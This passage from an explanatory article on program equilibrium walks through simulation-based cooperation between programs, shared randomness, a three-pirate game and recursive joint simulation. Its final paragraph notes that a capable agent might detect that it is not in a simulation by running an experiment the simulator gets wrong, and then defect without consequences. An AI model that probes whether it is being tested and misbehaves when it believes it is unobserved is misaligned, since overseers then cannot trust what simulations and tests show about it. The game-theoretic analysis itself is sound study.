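2. It runs all the programs again on the sequence that starts at 0.3. These copies have a count of one, so each first runs everyone on the sequence that starts at 0.02.
3. It now has a history of two rounds in which every player acted, and it chooses its real action based on that history.

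Every simulated program has a lower count than the program running it, so the process always ends. The copies can't tell whether anything comes after them, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. The umpire can see who stopped sharing first and fine that worker.

A program that stores its results also avoids repeating simulations. With three players and ε at 0.05, the average step is 19. Without stored results, a program at that step would run about 275 billion simulations, of which only 57 are different.

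The full history also helps with two players. Oesterheld's original program observes only one simulated action, so it can't check whether a partner who is supposed to randomise evenly between two actions is doing so. A program that observes many rounds can detect when its partner departs from an agreed pattern of alternating between the two actions.

### What shared randomness adds

If all the programs read the same random sequence, they are all at the same step and see the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can support almost every outcome that programs comparing code can, and some others where the players coordinate their random choices. The outcome only has to give each player strictly more than the others could hold them to as punishment. If a program uses private random numbers, the others see that it did so instead of seeing its action, and they can punish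 this too.

Without a shared sequence, each program is at its own step, so one may detect a defection that another misses. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one or two defect and the rest cooperate, each defector gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If all three defect, the first and second pirates get 14 each and the third gets nothing.
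- If two hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.
- If only one hires a lawyer and another defects, the lawyer makes no difference.

The third pirate is easy to punish, because the other two can defect and leave him with nothing. But the first or second pirate would still get 14 if the others defected too, so the other two can punish either of them effectively only if both hire a lawyer. With shared randomness, both see the defection and hire a lawyer, so the defector gets 9 instead of 10.

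Without it, the first pirate can submit a program that defects three quarters of the time, based on a random number that stays the same throughout each tree of simulations. Each of the other pirates then sees defection with a probability of at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. They both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate's expected share is

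$$\tfrac{9}{16}\times 9 + \tfrac{7}{16}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\times 14 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 10\right) = 10.75$$

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot guarantee cooperation between these pirates unless they have shared randomness or use tricks such as refusing to halt. The proof assigns each program a depth, the number of levels of simulation beneath it, and relies on the fact that a program can observe only what happens at lower depths.

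Let t be the greatest depth that the first pirate's program reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose it defects whenever it is at depth t or more. To deter this, the second pirate's program has to reach depth t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. But the second pirate could also defect at depth t + 1 or more, and deterring that would require the first pirate's program to reach depth t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which is impossible because t is the greatest depth it reaches that often.

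Programs that compare code can keep these pirates cooperating, because both other pirates will notice any change to the first pirate's program. Comparing code is therefore more powerful than simulation in this game, though it is much more fragile. Cooper and colleagues find that simulation without shared randomness does work when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the game with the umpire. A worker in that game who stops sharing with probability q gains 5q and loses 6q(1 − ε), so sharing is stable if ε is below 1/6.

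### Watching the same simulation

The players can also watch one simulation together instead of running each other's programs separately. Suppose a device simulates two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, shows the result to the real agents, and then lets them choose. If the simulated agents have no such device, the real agents still defect, because agents that see a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do.

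In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the simulated agents have a simulation device of their own, the agents they simulate have another, and so on. Each device has a 1% chance of failing to run, so the chain ends after 99 simulations on average. Every agent above the lowest level sees all the simulations beneath it. No agent can tell whether it is real or in a simulation that another pair is watching.

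Suppose both agents care only about real payoffs and cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that considers defecting has a 1% chance of being real, in which case it would get 3. Otherwise, it is simulated, and the agents above it will see the defection and defect themselves, so its real counterpart will get 1. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, while cooperating is worth 2. An agent that also valued its simulated payoffs would have a stronger reason to defect.

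Philosophers disagree about what probability an agent should give to being in each of two places that look the same to it. This matters little here, because the agent already knows how many simulations are beneath it when it chooses, so most of the competing methods give the same 1% chance that it is real.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to playing the dilemma repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.99, where the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Results about repeated games therefore apply here too, for any number of players. If the chance of refusal is small enough, any achievable payoffs can be stable, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to by punishing them.

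Unfair outcomes are again possible. One agent could insist on defecting, while the other cooperates, whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. That happens about 10.5% of the time, so the defecting agent would get about 2.10 and the other about 1.79. Mutual defection, which gives each agent 1, also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to use such a device only if it leaves all of them better off than before, but this unfair outcome meets that condition because both agents get more than 1.

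Joint simulation gives the agents the same history to respond to, as a shared random sequence does for separate programs. Either method could keep the pirates cooperating. Joint simulation requires the players to hand their decisions to agents that the simulator can run, but those agents don't have to read each other's code.

A causal agent can cooperate here without changing its view of Newcomb's problem. If it is in a simulation, its action affects what the real agents see and therefore what they do. The argument fails if the agent can tell whether it is in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent might find out by running an experiment whose result the simulator gets wrong. An agent that knew it was real could defect without consequences, even if every simulated copy had cooperated.
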